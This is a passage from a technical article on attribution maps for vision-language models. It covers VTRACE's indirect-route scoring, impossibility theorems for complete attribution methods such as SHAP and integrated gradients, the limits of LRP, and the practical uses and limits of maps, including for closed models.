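When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the picture can affect the answer indirectly, through the words of that reasoning. A map of direct contributions will then attribute the answer to those words and miss the picture's influence. VTRACE, from Yuan and colleagues, also traces these indirect effects.

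It first estimates how much each token contributes directly to every later token. The estimate compares what the earlier token adds, minus the average for its modality, with the total update that attention makes to the later token. VTRACE keeps only the positive values, scales them by the largest, and stores them in a matrix $\hat{W}$. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the contributions that pass through one intermediate token, and higher powers give longer routes. The sum over all routes has a closed form:

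$$R = \hat{W} + \hat{W}^2 + \hat{W}^3 + \dots = (\mathbf{I} - \hat{W})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

Suppose a patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to the word "badge", and the word contributes 0.6 to the answer. The patch's total contribution is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, four times its direct contribution. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the evidence was a police officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked it 164th of 176 patches, the strongest route raised it to 51st, and all routes together raised it to 2nd.

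The final score for token $r$ multiplies what leaves it by what enters it:

$$u_r = (1 + \text{In}_r) \times \text{Out}_r$$

Early tokens have more routes to the answer, and the incoming factor offsets this advantage. If every token contributed equally to every later one, the two factors would balance and all tokens would score the same. But the incoming factor also credits a patch for information it only passes on from elsewhere, so a high score doesn't mean that the evidence came from that patch.

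Yuan and colleagues tested how much each part of VTRACE contributes. The full method had an image-only insertion score of 0.631 and a deletion score of 0.327. Removing the indirect routes worsened the scores to 0.578 and 0.362. VTRACE takes about a quarter of a second to map a whole response after the response has been generated. For sequences of about 3,000 tokens, it uses 31 GB of memory, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP.

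These tests keep the written reasoning fixed while the program blurs the image. They show that the highlighted patches support the text the model wrote, but not that the model used that text to reach its answer. The model might have reached "police officer" before it wrote "badge". Replacing "badge" with another word and letting the model finish would test whether the word affected the answer, and blurring the cap and having the model reason again from the start would test whether that part of the image did.

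### A theorem about attribution scores

The difficulties so far come from experiments, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on a whole family of methods. The proof concerns a user who wants to know whether a small change to one feature would change the model's output.

Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A *complete* method has scores that add up to the difference between the output for the input $x$ and the average output for a baseline:

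$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X_{\text{baseline}})]$$

A method is *linear* in this sense if it scores each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do. Then any test that relies only on the scores satisfies

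$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability of a correct verdict when the output responds to the feature, and specificity is the probability of a correct verdict when it does not. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Flipping a coin already reaches the limit on how high the two can be together, so attribution scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

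A small example shows why. Let $x$ be the sharpness of the racket, from 0 for fully blurred to 1 for fully sharp. One model's score for "yes" is $x$. A second model's score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. Both scores rise by 1 between the fully blurred and the fully sharp racket, so a complete method gives the racket an attribution of 1 in both models. But slightly blurring the sharp racket lowers the first model's score and doesn't change the second's.

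The score of 1 correctly predicts what happens if someone blurs the racket completely. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the change reaches the baseline. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to using a heatmap to predict the effect of small changes than the effect of removal, although the scores may also fail to predict removal when many features interact.

LRP doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Its relevance is supposed to add up to the output itself, with no baseline, and AttnLRP loses part of even that total. In the example, LRP can tell the two models apart. The second model can be written as

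$$f(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 0.5)$$

For the sharp racket, the basic rule assigns $x$ 2 through the first term and −2 through the second, and assigns the remaining 1 to the constant. The racket therefore scores 0 in this model and 1 in the other. These scores are right for small changes, but the 0 is misleading about removal, since fully blurring the racket would eliminate the "yes". The theorem doesn't apply to LRP because LRP lacks the property that made the other score useful, and AttnLRP's special rules for attention and normalisation don't guarantee a correct answer about either small changes or removal.

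The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did no better on images. However, the image tests were about whether single pixels matter, a much finer question than whether a racket matters.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit. Giving each feature one score fails even for very simple functions if a group of features is correlated. The paper also gives a positive result for methods that score groups of features together. This seems relevant to images, where neighbouring patches of the same racket are rarely independent.

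### The case for using maps

A defender of maps can accept all of this and still argue that a map only has to suggest something worth testing. Mask searches revealed that a COVID-19 classifier sometimes relied on printed characters, and this discovery was valuable because researchers could check it. The gaze heads were also first identified by an attention score, and they became evidence about causes only after Gandikota and Bau intervened on them.

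Maps can also improve answers directly. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* used LLaVA-1.5's own attention to choose a region, then gave the model an enlarged crop of it. Accuracy on questions about text in photographs rose from 47.8% to 55.2%, and on a benchmark of very high-resolution images from 42.4% to 62.3%. Crops chosen with three outside vision models reached no more than 49.4% on the text questions, so an extra crop alone doesn't explain the gain. The method helped less with questions about counting and relations, which often require more than one region.

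Yuan and colleagues used VTRACE in training, giving 50% more weight to the response tokens with the highest attribution. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 64.0% to 65.3%. Giving the same extra weight to randomly chosen tokens would show how much of this small gain depends on the attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times. In their example, a user wants to know whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. Detecting a 1% change in the output with over 90% reliability takes roughly 20,000 runs. They also note that mask searches, including iGOS++, often work better in practice than SHAP or integrated gradients, though without guarantees. A map that narrows the search to a few regions could make repeated testing practical, even if some of its suggestions are wrong.

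### Models without public weights

LRP, gradients, attention maps and redirecting a model's heads all require access to the model's internal values. EAGLE and the usual removal tests require the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If a company's service returns only text, researchers can still change the picture and count the answers, as Tartaglini and colleagues did. With 20 samples per picture, the standard error of an answer's frequency can be as large as 11 percentage points, so a deletion curve with 21 pictures would take 420 requests and still be rough.

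Most of the evidence about maps therefore comes from fairly small open models, such as the Qwen models Gandikota and Bau studied, which have 2 to 32 billion parameters. It is unclear how well these results carry over to larger models. Xing and colleagues compared models whose language components ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found no significant effect of size on their maps (p = 0.121). That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that size makes no difference. In the Qwen models, the best number of heads for redirection differed with size, from 10 at 2 billion parameters to 500 at 32 billion.

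The design of the vision system had a significant effect in Xing and colleagues' comparison (p = 0.0008). Developers of closed models rarely publish that design, so outsiders can't easily tell which open models would be a good guide to closed ones.
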